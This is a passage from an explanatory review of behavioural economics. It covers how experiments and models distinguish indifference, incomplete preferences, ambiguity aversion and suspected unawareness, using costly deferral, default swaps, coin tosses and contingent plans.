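The result was sharper when subjects were grouped by a personality questionnaire, in which they rated statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". Among those who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, but only 47% of the most indecisive third were. Among those who could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%. Forcing a choice seems to have reduced consistency mainly among indecisive people. One would expect this if some of them could not compare the headsets, but also if they compared them slowly.

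### Letting people choose more than one

A subject who may pick only one headset cannot report a tie. If two headsets are tied for her, she may pick one on the first menu and the other on the next, and look inconsistent. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment avoids this by letting people select as many items as they liked. All 282 subjects saw the same 50 menus of gift-card pairs. About half of them, 138 people, had no option to defer. The rest could also defer, which cost 30p out of £2.40 if the computer drew that menu. Anyone who had selected every pair on the drawn menu received one of them at random.

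This gives people separate ways to express a tie and an inability to compare. A subject who finds two pairs tied can select both and let chance decide, at no cost, while one who cannot compare them can pay to wait. Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with those of three kinds of agent: one with a complete ranking, one that accepts any option as long as no other is better, and one that accepts only an option that is clearly the best. He counted a person as well explained if the best-fitting ranking differed from their choices by no more than five decisions, with partial credit for selections that were partly right. No simulated person who chose at random came close to meeting this threshold.

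Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, finds that either a complete or an incomplete ranking explains the choices of around 55% of subjects well. A complete ranking fits 33% best, and an incomplete one fits 22% best. A complete ranking was the best fit for 44% of those who had to choose, but for only 22% of those who could defer. The two groups took part on different dates, so they may have differed in other ways. But the comparison suggests that some people who seem to have complete preferences in an ordinary experiment would decline to choose if allowed to.

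Of the 37 people who fitted the clear-best rule, 30 had both ties and gaps in the ranking that Gerasimou recovered. The same person could select two pairs of gift cards together on some menus and refuse to choose between two other pairs. Neither a general habit of deferring nor a general lack of interest in gift cards would explain this.

It is less clear whether the labels describe lasting preferences. Gerasimou split each person's decisions into the first 25 and the last 25 and fitted the three rules to each half. Among the people who could defer and whose choices the rules explained well, only 15 of 74 had the same best-fitting rule in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one, perhaps because they worked out what they wanted as they chose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness,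 which comes from limited information, and assertive incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. An experiment that lasts less than an hour or so may find a good deal of the tentative kind.

Selecting every option on a menu does not always mean that a person is indifferent. People who had to choose selected the whole menu 8.5% of the time, and those who could defer did so 6.9% of the time. Some of those who had to choose may have been unable to compare the options, so they selected them all and left the decision to chance.

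Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, tried to make ties more visible by paying people to report them. His 214 subjects chose among four paid tasks, such as doing sums or checking spelling. They could select several, and one of those was then drawn at random. They faced each menu twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to a cent that grew with the number of tasks selected. A subject might leave out an equally good task when there was no bonus, or add a very slightly worse one when there was. If she made the same selection both times, Bouacida could take it as exactly the tasks she thought best.

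He could do this on every menu for 18% of subjects, and almost all of them chose consistently with a complete ranking. For another 40% he could only set limits on the best tasks in each menu, which included everything the subject selected without the bonus and nothing beyond what she selected with it. Most of the remaining subjects broke this pattern on only one or two menus, perhaps by mistake. More than half of all selections contained at least two tasks. Practising the tasks first made subjects' preferences stricter, but ties remained common. The bonus cannot distinguish an exact tie from a preference worth less than a cent or so, which hardly matters for most purposes.

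Across all of Bouacida's subjects, 40% of the sets of selections made with the bonus fitted a complete and transitive ranking. Allowing for either unnoticed differences or incomplete preferences raised that share only slightly. But 96% fitted a complete ranking combined with a standard that changes from menu to menu, so that a task good enough to select on one menu might not be on another. A person who selects two tasks may therefore think that both will do while still liking one of them better. The subjects couldn't defer, though, so those unable to compare two tasks had no separate way to show it.

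Repeating a menu is another possible check. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed people the same 15 menus of lotteries several times without feedback, to find out whether they become more consistent with practice or behave throughout like people with ties. If Mara switched between A and B on repeated menus, that alone wouldn't show that she finds them tied, because she might also switch if she couldn't compare them. The recruiter would learn more by repeating the choice between A and B+. If A and B were tied for Mara and she noticed the £50, she should stop choosing A.

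### Bad options, long menus and unwelcome choices

Paying to defer is evidence against indifference, but it doesn't prove that the options are incomparable, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. Their first experiment included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare and deferring could only lose money. Of the 147 people who could defer and had passed the quiz on the instructions, 58 deferred on at least one of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because the reason for their deferrals on longer menus was unclear. The main results also hold with these people included. But neither the second experiment nor the gift-card experiment had one-item menus, so some of the people who deferred there may also have had reasons unrelated to comparison.

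Outside the laboratory, the most obvious reason to defer is that all the options are bad. A shopper who dislikes both coats in a shop leaves without one, even if she can easily rank them. In the headset experiments, deferring did not let winners avoid the options, because they eventually had to take a headset from the menu.

Offering the options one at a time helps to show why someone chose neither. Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. If he had thought both were bad, he would also have turned down each one on its own. His behaviour doesn't fit indifference either, since an indifferent person can take either one.

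People can also defer because a menu is too long. Bouacida notes that a model by Gerasimou, in which the agent may choose nothing, covers this overload as well as indecision. Overload should make deferral more common as menus grow, but in the gift-card experiment deferral became rarer. People deferred on 12% of menus with two pairs, 7% with three and 4% with four.

An inability to compare can make deferral less common as menus get longer. Imagine someone with one clear favourite among the six pairs who cannot compare the other five with each other. She defers whenever her favourite is missing, which happens on two-thirds of two-item menus, half of three-item menus and a third of four-item menus. Real subjects deferred much less often than that, but their deferral rate also fell as menus grew. Four items is still a short list, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens with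 40. With a list that long, one could add an option that is plainly better than all the others. This should end a deferral caused by incomparability, but someone overwhelmed by the length of the list might not notice the new option.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who can't compare two options may refuse to pay for a delay. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, point out that waiting is useful only to a person who expects to be able to compare the options later. If Mara is sure she will be no better at weighing money against the city in a week, she gains nothing by waiting. She may even find having the choice painful. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's test would then fail to detect her inability to compare, because she would commit and collect the bonus just as an indifferent person would.

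The model in that paper suggests a way to identify someone who hates facing two incomparable options, because she prefers having either one alone to having both. Someone who fears being tempted by the second option would want it removed, but would not want to be left with it alone. Someone who dislikes the effort of thinking might also be glad to lose either option, so that remains a rival explanation. But indifference alone gives someone no reason to pay for a shorter menu. If Mara is indifferent between the two jobs, she won't mind if either firm withdraws its offer. If she can't compare them and hates having to try, she might pay to have one withdrawn, and she wouldn't much care which.

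## How can ambiguity aversion be told from incomplete preferences?

The headset and gift card choices involved no unknown odds. When the odds are unknown, someone who holds back may be able to rank her options and rank the uncertain one lower. Suppose Mara has $5 and can trade it for a ticket that pays $10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. She knows only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the ticket's expected value is between $3 and $7 (treating dollars as utility). She keeps the $5.

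Her choice of the cash fits both rules. Under the worst-case rule, the ticket is worth $3 to her, so she prefers the $5 in cash. Under Bewley's unanimity rule, she can't rank the two because $5 lies between the ticket's lowest and highest values, $3 and $7, so by inertia she stays with the default, which is the cash.

### Swapping the default

The rules lead to different choices if Mara starts with the ticket and someone offers her $5 for it. Under the worst-case rule, she sells, as she would for anything over $3. Under the unanimity rule with inertia, she keeps the ticket unless the offer is above $7.

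| Sure sum | Worst-case rule, either default | Unanimity rule, cash is the default | Unanimity rule, ticket is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Ticket | Ticket | Ticket |
| $5 | Cash | Cash | Ticket |
| $8 | Cash | Cash | Cash |

The test is to swap the default and see whether her choice changes with it. If she takes the $5 both times, she is averse to the unknown odds. If she keeps whatever she started with, she may be unable to rank the two options.

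She might also keep what she has because she is indifferent between the ticket and $5. A small sweetener tests for this, as it did for the two jobs. If she is indifferent, she will sell the ticket for $6 and will pay $4 to get it. Under the unanimity rule, she refuses both trades.

The test works only if the uncertain option is sometimes the default, because Mara may refuse to leave a safe position at many different prices and still have complete preferences. Suppose she holds cash and can either buy or sell a ticket that pays its holder $10 if the ball is red. Under the worst-case rule, she buys only below $3. She sells only above $7, because the worst case for a seller is a 0.7 chance of red. At prices in between she does nothing, which looks like inertia.

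In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) describe the same feature in a family of models that includes the worst-case rule. They analyse an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown odds. A formula that weights the worst case against the best case fitted 43% of the subjects better than a single probability distribution did, while the single distribution fitted better for 45%. People's choices were about as consistent with maximising some utility function as they were in a similar experiment with known odds. This counts in favour of complete preferences, since people who could not rank the portfolios might have chosen more erratically. But the subjects could not decline to choose, and someone who can't rank her options may still follow a consistent rule when she must choose, as Gilboa and colleagues' agent does by falling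 back on the worst-case rule.

The swap cannot separate incomplete preferences from pessimism about change. Suppose Mara applies the worst-case rule to the change she would be making, instead of to what she would end up with. If she gives up the ticket for $5 and the chance of red is 0.7, she loses $2 on average. If she gives up $5 for the ticket and the chance is 0.3, she also loses $2 on average. She therefore refuses to trade in either direction. She would make the same choices if she were undecided and followed the unanimity rule with inertia, because an option beats the default under every distribution exactly when the smallest expected gain from switching is positive.

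### Free to wait, or forced to choose

One person can also be both averse to unknown odds and unable to commit. Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, gives an agent two rankings, one for when she can postpone a choice and one for when she can't. If she can postpone it, she commits to an option only if it is at least as good under every distribution in her set of priors C, and otherwise she waits. If she has to choose now, she values an option f at

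V(f) = (1 − ε) × E_p[u(f)] + ε × (the lowest value of E_q[u(f)] over all q in C),

where p is her best guess and ε, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much weight she gives to the worst case.

Suppose Mara's best guess is that red has an even chance, and that ε is one half. The ticket is then worth half of $5 plus half of $3, or $4. If she has to choose between the ticket and $5, she takes the cash, but if she can wait until somebody counts the balls, she waits. The recruiter from the earlier examples might correctly conclude from the first choice that she dislikes unknown odds and from the second that she can't make up her mind.

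Mara's forced choices alone would give a misleading picture of her beliefs, because she values every bet on this urn like a worst-case agent who thinks the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. An observer can learn the full range, from 0.3 to 0.7, only from her willingness to wait. The observer can then work out ε by also offering her a ticket that pays $10 on black. The worst case for each ticket is $3 and her best guesses of their values add up to $10, so the forced values of the two tickets add up to $10 − $4ε. If Mara values each ticket at $4, the total is $8 and ε is one half.

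If ε is zero, she isn't averse to ambiguity, but she still defers. Kopylov illustrates this with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. If she can wait to learn the mix, she should put off choosing between a bet on red and a bet on green. She has no reason to put off choosing between red and "green or blue", because the second bet wins on 60 balls out of 90 whatever the mix. If ε is one, she is Gilboa and colleagues' agent. Kopylov cites an early experiment by Becker and Brownson in which the average weight on the worst case was 0.768. That weight would make Mara's ticket worth about $3.46. Later experiments have had mixed results.

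In this model, ambiguity aversion and incomplete preferences both come from having more than one distribution in C, so evidence of one isn't evidence against the other. But Kopylov's agent waits because she expects to know more later, and she always has a complete ranking for choices she must make today. Her ranking is incomplete only in that she won't yet commit to some choices. Kopylov also acknowledges that people may postpone a choice just to avoid thinking about it or to keep their freedom, and suggests making them pay a little to wait, as Danan and Ziegelmeyer did.

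### Raising the stakes

Hill's agent demands agreement across a larger set of priors when a decision matters more, so she might be unable to decide on a large bet but able to decide on a small one on the same urn. Suppose Mara can bet on red at even money, and her best guess is a 0.6 chance of red. For a $10 bet, she considers only chances from 0.55 to 0.65. All of these are above 0.5, so she bets. For a $1 million bet, she considers chances from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of these favour betting and others don't, so she cannot decide and would pay somebody to decide for her.

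She might instead want to hand over the decision because the other person knows more about the urn. Hill's test compares what she would pay to delegate when $1 million is at stake and when $10 is. If the other person's information is worth paying for at the higher stakes, it must also be worth something at the lower stakes, so someone who delegates for information will pay at least a little in both cases. But a person who delegates because she lacks confidence may pay a lot when $1 million is at stake and nothing when $10 is.

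A worst-case agent behaves differently from both. If the chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, her lowest expected result is a loss of 40% of the stake, so she turns the bet down whatever the stake. She has no reason to pay someone else to decide unless she expects to gain from what they know.

In practice, the small payment would be hard to detect. If information about the $1 million bet is worth $1,000 to Mara, the same information about the $10 bet is worth one cent, and she might not bother to pay it. The comparison also assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount. For those who don't, Hill replaces the $10 with the sum they value as much as a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 million.

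### Letting chance decide

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran an experiment without defaults or delays. They showed 55 people at Maastricht University a list of 21 choices between two urns, each holding a total of 100 red and black balls. Subjects won €15 if their chosen colour came up. Urn A held 100 red balls in the first row and five fewer red balls in each later row. Urn B stayed the same, and nobody in the room knew its mix of colours because a colleague had filled and sealed it. In any row, subjects could select "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair chance device would then pick for them.

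Someone who follows the worst-case rule should leave the choice to chance in one row at most. If urn B's lowest chance of winning is 30%, it is as good as urn A in the row where A offers 30%. In every other row one urn is better, and taking it beats tossing a coin between the two. The same goes for anyone who gives urn B a single value, whether she uses a best guess or some fixed mixture of the best and worst cases. But if a subject takes seriously every chance from 33% to 47% and follows the unanimity rule, she cannot rank the urns in the rows where A offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and she might leave all three to chance.

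Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 subjects who made a plainly inferior choice in the first or last row, such as taking urn B over a certain win. Of the other 35, 48% left the choice to chance in two or more rows, and most of these did so in consecutive rows. The results were similar with all subjects included.

To find out whether people were just making mistakes when the urns were close in value, the researchers replaced urn B with a sure €7.50 for a new group. In that group, 90% left the choice to chance at most once. People might also have left the choice to chance because they barely notice the difference between, say, a 40% and a 45% probability. The researchers estimated each subject's sensitivity to probabilities from 33 other lotteries, and only 3 of the 17 who had repeatedly left the choice to chance were insensitive enough for this to explain their behavior.

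In a third group, urn B paid €20 and urn A still paid €15. This should move the unranked rows towards higher chances of winning with urn A. For the subject with chances from 0.33 to 0.47, the unranked rows would now run from 45% to 60%. Subjects did leave the choice to chance significantly more often at 55% and 60%. They also did so in slightly more rows overall, as the theory predicts, but that difference was not significant.

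The 2015 paper concluded that about half of the subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences. However, some models of ambiguity aversion allow a person with complete preferences to prefer a coin toss between the two urns to either urn. Under the worst-case rule, the toss is worth only the average of the urns' values, since urn A's known odds do nothing to offset the uncertainty about urn B. More flexible models drop this property, which economists call certainty independence. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore gave the subjects who seemed to have incomplete preferences another task, which measured how much they would pay for the toss (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025, *Difficult Decisions*). Someone with complete preferences who chooses the toss in row after row must like it better than either urn, and so should pay something for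 it. If she won't pay anything, she is probably using the toss to avoid a choice she can't make.

About half of these subjects made choices consistent with incomplete preferences, about a third with a liking for randomization, and the rest with both. Roughly a quarter of all subjects therefore showed clear signs of incomplete preferences, compared with about half in the earlier version. The true share could be higher, because someone who can't compare the urns and hates trying might also pay to have chance decide.

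### What no complete ranking allows

Halevy and colleagues looked for answers that would rule out complete preferences even for people who like to randomize. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students in Toronto saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, they reported what known chance of winning a lottery would be as good as a bet on that shape. They could give a range instead of one figure, and if a lottery's chance of winning fell in that range, a coin toss decided between the bet and the lottery. They also chose one of the two bets or a mixture of them.

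Suppose Mara gives the range 45% to 55% for both shapes. At 55%, she is willing to toss a coin between a bet on the left shape and a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, even though she could simply have the lottery. If her preferences are complete, the toss must be at least as good for her as the lottery. The same is true of a toss involving the right shape. Models of ambiguity aversion normally assume convexity, which means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. An equal mixture of the two tosses gives Mara the 55% lottery half of the time and one of the two bets the other half. She is equally likely to get either bet, and exactly one shape is larger, so she has a 50% chance of winning when she gets a bet. Her overall chance is 52.5%, which is known and clearly worse than 55%. Her answers therefore cannot come from complete and convex preferences.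 They fit the unanimity rule if she thinks the left shape's chance of being larger is somewhere between 45% and 55%, which puts the right shape's chance in the same range.

In 53% of rounds, subjects chose as if they held a single probability. In 41% they gave at least one range. In those rounds, their answers conflicted with the usual models based on sets of priors 90% of the time, and with every complete and convex ranking 43% of the time (assuming, as the analysis does, that people treat each question separately). Of the rounds in which subjects mixed the two bets, Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% to indifference, 38% to hedging and 30% to incomplete preferences. The 30% is a lower bound, because people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that fit a complete ranking.

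The worst-case rule did badly. It predicts two single figures that add up to 100% or less, but subjects gave two single figures adding up to less than 100%, and otherwise chose as the rule predicts, in only 0.5% of rounds. This doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is rare in general, since most people in the Maastricht experiment preferred the known urn when it offered an even chance, as Ellsberg would have expected. People may dislike a sealed urn more than they dislike uncertainty about something they can see.

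One comparison suggests that the source of the uncertainty matters. Subjects saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with practically the same areas, and were about equally good at picking the larger shape, with 58% correct for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, half the subjects rated both bets at exactly 50%, and 32% gave a range. For the rectangles, only 18% rated both bets at 50%, and 54% gave a range. Judging a rectangle means combining two lengths, which seems to have left people unsure of the odds, while they more often saw the squares as having even odds.

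### Unknown odds or unsettled tastes

Preferences over bets can be incomplete for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Suppose one gamble pays $14 with probability 2/3 and $2 with probability 1/3, while another pays $9 with probability 2/3 and $11 with probability 1/3. The first pays $10 on average and the second about $9.67. Mara might know all of this and still not know whether an extra 33 cents on average is enough to make up for the risk of getting only $2.

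In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used gambles like these to separate beliefs from tastes. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. For each of 50 pairs of gambles, 639 online subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say they didn't know. The experimenters told them that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and choose a gamble for them from a different pair. It would ignore any pair they said they didn't know how to rank, so they had a reason not to give a ranking that might lead the algorithm to choose badly for them.

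In this experiment, 39% of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so for only about 3% of all pairs. Subjects seemed to distinguish this answer from a tie. When the same gamble appeared on both sides, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. A separate group faced deliberately complicated gambles with some payoffs hidden, and 76% of them said "don't know" at least once.

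Unknown odds don't seem to be the main reason subjects answered "don't know", since many who felt sure of the odds did so too. Of the subjects who felt certain about the chance of a verb, 36% gave at least one "don't know", compared with 43% of those who didn't. Among the uncertain, those with wider ranges were no more likely to answer "don't know". When Nielsen and Rigotti ran the experiment with known odds of one third or one half, 37% of subjects still couldn't rank at least one pair. They conclude that imprecise tastes matter more than imprecise beliefs. But beliefs may play some part. Among people who thought the chance was about one half, those who were unsure of it answered "don't know" for 3% of pairs, compared with 2% for those who knew the odds.

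This seems to conflict with the Maastricht results, where repeated use of the coin toss nearly disappeared once urn B was gone. Part of the explanation is that both urns in Maastricht's original task offered the same prizes, €15 or nothing, so subjects only had to decide which gave them the better chance. Their tastes for risk didn't matter, whereas in the word-of-the-day experiment the amounts differed too. But tastes for risk could have mattered in the Maastricht group that chose between a risky urn and €7.50, and few people in that group seemed unable to decide. However, they faced fewer choices, and they could avoid choosing only by saying that they were indifferent.

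The remedy for the ticket is to repeat the default swap with an urn that everyone knows holds 50 red balls and 50 black. If the unknown odds kept Mara from ranking the options, she can now rank them, and her choice stops following the default. If she still keeps whatever she starts with, she may be unsure how much risk she is willing to take.

Forcing people to choose also changed the results. Each subject in the word-of-the-day experiment ranked the same pairs twice, once with the options "the same" and "don't know" and once without them, in random order. When subjects ranked one gamble strictly higher in the free version, they picked the other one in the forced version 14% of the time. Cycles were also more common in the forced version. Counting every reversal as a sign of incomplete preferences would mean that 98% of subjects have them, but this figure is much weaker evidence than the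 39% because people also reverse themselves through carelessness or because they change their minds. Reversals were most common on the pairs that other people most often said they couldn't rank, which somewhat supports the view that some of them reflect incomplete preferences.

Outside experiments, nobody records who was unsure. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that even totals, such as vote counts, can sometimes rule out that everyone has complete preferences. They give each option an upper and a lower utility, much as Mara's ticket has $7 and $3, and use an instrumental variable, an outside factor that helps separate one influence on choices from others. They apply the method to Ohio's 2018 mid-term elections. Rejecting complete preferences for everyone would mean that some voters could not rank the options, but it would not show whether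 unknown odds were the reason.

### Regret and responsibility

Someone who keeps the ticket when offered $5 may be afraid of regretting the sale if a red ball comes out. Sautua (2017), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, tested this explanation against indecision over unknown odds. Participants in different conditions chose between two simple gambles for real money, one of which was the status quo. Inertia was large, and regret aversion and indecision were equally important causes of it. An experimenter who attributed all the default-following in a swap test to incomplete preferences could therefore overstate them considerably. In another experiment, on spreading money across gambles, Sautua (2016) found that some people stuck with a status quo gamble under ambiguity in a way that the major theories of ambiguity can't explain. For example, the worst-case rule gives Mara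 no reason to keep a ticket just because she already owns it.

The urn with known odds also helps separate fear of regret from ambiguity aversion. If Mara fears regret, she may refuse $6 for a ticket with an even chance of $10, even though it pays only $5 on average. If the unknown odds were her only reason for refusing before, she will sell. The drop in default-following when the odds become known therefore roughly measures how much of it was due to ambiguity, provided that people don't fear regret more when the odds are unknown.

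Regret seems less of a problem for experiments without a default. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* is a meta-analysis of 59 estimates from 13 papers on five ways of avoiding a decision, including delegating it and deferring it. Only keeping the status quo reliably reduced regret. However, the regret people fear beforehand is what would affect their choice, and it may differ from what they feel afterwards.

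Cettolin and Riedl argue from a calculation that the objection doesn't hold for their own experiment. Wanting to avoid blaming themselves for the result could explain why people repeatedly use the coin toss only if they mind regret more than they enjoy having chosen well. Such people should also use the coin toss repeatedly when choosing between a risky urn and €7.50, and hardly anyone did. Halevy and colleagues test a different kind of regret, in which people pick the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. That rule limits how wide a range people can give for a shape, and 73% of the ranges were inconsistent with the rule.

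The same evidence bears on whether people just want someone else to decide. A chance device contains no information about the urns, so nobody in Maastricht could have used it to make a better-informed choice. If people wanted to avoid responsibility for its own sake, they should have wanted this just as much when one of the options was a sure €7.50. In the word-of-the-day experiment, answering "don't know" didn't relieve anyone of a decision, because the algorithm chose the final gamble whatever they answered. But Halevy and colleagues object that this arrangement gives people no strict incentive to answer truthfully, and that someone who would prefer a coin toss between two gambles cannot train the algorithm to toss one.

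## When does paying to delay show that an agent suspects it is unaware of something?

Suppose B will hold its offer open for another month only if Mara pays £100. She prefers B to A and knows how likely the bonus is. People pay to keep their options open for much more ordinary reasons than suspecting there are kinds of work they have never thought of, so if Mara pays, the recruiter may be wrong to conclude that she has this suspicion.

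### Why waiting is worth paying for

Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, describes a person choosing between sunscreen and an umbrella before she knows the weather. Suppose sunscreen is worth 2 to her in sun and 0 in rain, an umbrella is worth 0 in sun and 2 in rain, and a hat is worth 1 in either (Piermont uses these numbers in a similar example). A shop will set some items aside today and let her pick one of them tomorrow. Having both the sunscreen and the umbrella set aside is worth 2 to her whatever the weather, compared with 1 for the hat alone, so she would pay extra for the pair. She would pay to delay her choice even though she has thought of every item and every kind of weather.

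*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies an agent with preferences of this kind. She likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu it contains, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Economists have sometimes taken this as a sign that she expects something she cannot foresee.

Piermont proves that every ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms can be explained without assuming that the agent suspects it is unaware of something. He turns each taste that Kreps's agent might turn out to have into a state of the world. He then constructs an agent who has heard of every option, doesn't know the state today but will know it tomorrow, and whose knowledge fits the same ranking. Wanting a longer menu therefore doesn't prove that a person suspects something is missing, although such a suspicion can make them want one.

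Someone who can't compare her options may also want to wait. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent whose private ranking may have gaps and who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under standard assumptions, even the smallest gap makes this agent find every menu at least as good as any smaller menu inside it. So a person who follows the rule and is ever in doubt can't also want to keep biscuits out of the house to avoid temptation. Arlegi and colleagues avoid this result by separating doubts that a person expects to clear up from doubts that she expects to last, which allows the same person to want some menus longer and others shorter.

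Koida links indecision and flexibility more tightly. His main assumption is that adding an option to a menu helps the agent exactly when no option already on the menu, and no lottery over those options, is at least as good in her private ranking. It follows that the utility functions that disagree when she can't rank two options are the same ones that describe her possible future tastes. On that assumption, a recruiter who knew which menus Mara would pay to lengthen could work out which jobs she can't compare, but would learn nothing about jobs she hasn't heard of.

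Paying to experiment is no better evidence that an agent suspects it is unaware of something. In Halpern and colleagues' main model, an agent may give up something today to learn what causes what even though it is certain that the truth is among the possibilities it already has in mind. It never doubts its current beliefs, even if events have repeatedly proved it wrong. Halpern and colleagues had to extend the model to describe an agent that has such doubts.

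### Offering every plan the agent can write

Piermont's test removes the ordinary reasons for waiting by letting the agent write any contingent plan it likes, which should be just as good as waiting. For example, Hal, who will buy a phone in six months, might tell his mother to "buy x if it costs less than $500, and otherwise buy y".

A contingent plan, in Piermont's definition, is a finite list of statements with one option assigned to each. The list must be such that, whatever happens, Hal will know exactly one of the statements to be true when the time comes. The plan then always names a single phone. Write c(φ) for the phone assigned to the statement φ. The plan is acceptable if Hal knows today that, whichever φ he comes to know,

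- c(φ) will be available, and
- he will not know of any available phone that he prefers to c(φ).

c(φ) can meet the second condition without being the best phone. If Hal will still be unsure whether he prefers x or y, c(φ) can be either, because he won't know that the other is better.

Piermont's first theorem states that a fully aware agent always has an acceptable plan. It assumes that there are finitely many possible states, that each state has a best option, and that the agent has heard of every option in every state. The proof constructs the plan by grouping together the states that Hal won't be able to tell apart in six months. For each group, it finds a statement that he will know to be true in that group and in no other. It then picks any state in the group and assigns the phone that is best in that state. When the time comes, Hal will still think that this state may be the true one,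 so he can't know that another phone is better.

By the second theorem, an agent who finds every contingent plan unacceptable knows that there may be an option she is unaware of. Suppose instead that Hal rejects every plan although he is sure that he has heard of every phone. Now imagine a second Hal who has heard of every phone in all possible states, including those that the first Hal has ruled out. By the first theorem, the second Hal has an acceptable plan. But whether a plan is acceptable depends only on the states that Hal considers possible, and in those states the two Hals are the same. The first Hal must therefore find that plan acceptable too, which contradicts the assumption.

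Refusing every plan and paying to wait is evidence that an agent suspects he is unaware of something, but the suspicion may be wrong. Suppose Hal is going to buy a phone. In one state, only phones x and y exist, and they are worth 0 and 1 to him. In the other state there is also a phone z, worth 2, and he will have heard of it by the time he buys. He can't tell today which state he is in. Every plan he can write today gives him y at best, and if z exists, he will know when he buys that it is better. So he rejects every plan and would pay to wait. But if the first state is the true one, there is no third phone, and Hal has been aware of everything all along.

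### Why the other causes drop out

If an agent has already thought of everything she might learn by waiting and everything she might then choose, she can write down today what she would choose in each case. That plan gets her exactly what waiting would, so she has no reason to pay extra to wait. Subjects in the costly-deferral experiments couldn't write such plans, which is one reason their payments are hard to interpret.

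If Mara is indifferent, she can write "take B" and lose nothing. If the jobs are nearly tied, say £20 apart, naming the wrong one costs her at most £20, so she would not pay £100 to avoid that mistake.

Ambiguity aversion can make people willing to pay for a delay, but they should stop paying once they can write plans. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which either 30 or 70 are red, and nobody knows which is more likely. Mara can have $5 or a ticket that pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is red. Someone will count the red ones tomorrow. Like Kopylov's agent, she gives half the weight to her best guess, that the two mixes are equally likely, and half to the worst case.

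| What Mara does | Average on her best guess | Worst case | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 now | $5 | $5 | $5.00 |
| Takes the ticket now | $5 | $3 | $4.00 |
| Waits for the count, then chooses | $6 | $5 | $5.50 |
| Signs "ticket if 70 are red, otherwise cash" | $6 | $5 | $5.50 |

If she had to choose between committing to one option and waiting, she would pay up to 50 cents to wait. Once she can sign the plan, she won't pay anything to wait, because the plan is worth as much to her as waiting is.

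Piermont doesn't discuss ambiguity aversion by name, but he lets the agent combine the states into a single ranking by any rule that never ranks an option lower for being better in some state. The worst-case rule meets that condition, and the first theorem still holds. Some ambiguity-averse people expect to make a choice tomorrow that they disagree with today. That gives them a reason to pay for the plan, which would stop them from changing their minds, but no reason to pay to avoid it.

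If Mara can't weigh pay against the city and never will, she can accept the plan "take B", because she won't know at the end of the month that A is better. She may even be keen to commit to it. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, 2012) models an agent who fears that, whenever she is undecided, she will pick what turns out to be the worst of the options she couldn't rule out. She therefore prefers menus that leave her fewer such options. In Piermont's test, such an agent would be more likely to pay for a plan than to escape one.

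### Putting a price on being bound

Piermont measures how much an agent dislikes committing by asking for the contingent plan she likes best and the smallest payment she would accept to be bound by it. The experimenter then draws a sum of money at random. If the sum is smaller than the payment she named, she gets nothing and remains free to choose later. Otherwise, she receives the sum and the experimenter carries out her plan.

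This gives Hal a reason to name his true price. Suppose that being bound by his best plan would cost him $40. If he names $30 and the draw is $35, he is bound and receives $5 less than being bound costs him. If he names $50 and the draw is $45, he stays free but misses a deal that would have left him $5 better off. He also has a reason to report his best plan, because the less it costs him to be bound, the more he gains from whatever sum he receives. If he has an acceptable plan, he should report it and name a price of zero.

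The experimenter can't tell from a positive price how likely Hal thinks it is that he is missing something. Hal might name $40 because he sees a 10% chance of discovering a phone worth $400 more to him, or a 40% chance of one worth $100 more. He can't describe the phone, so the experimenter can't independently check what it would be worth.

The price may also change in an unusual way when someone mentions a new option. Piermont gives a numerical version of the story in which Hal's mother hires him to write a program but doesn't mention a third programming language. At first the worker knows of two actions, and the better of them would give him 3 in one possible state and 4 in the other. He values his freedom at exactly those amounts. The employer then mentions a third action, worth 2 to him in the first state and 5 in the second. He now values his freedom at 6 in the first state and 5 in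 the second, even though with all three actions he could get only 3 and 5 on his own.

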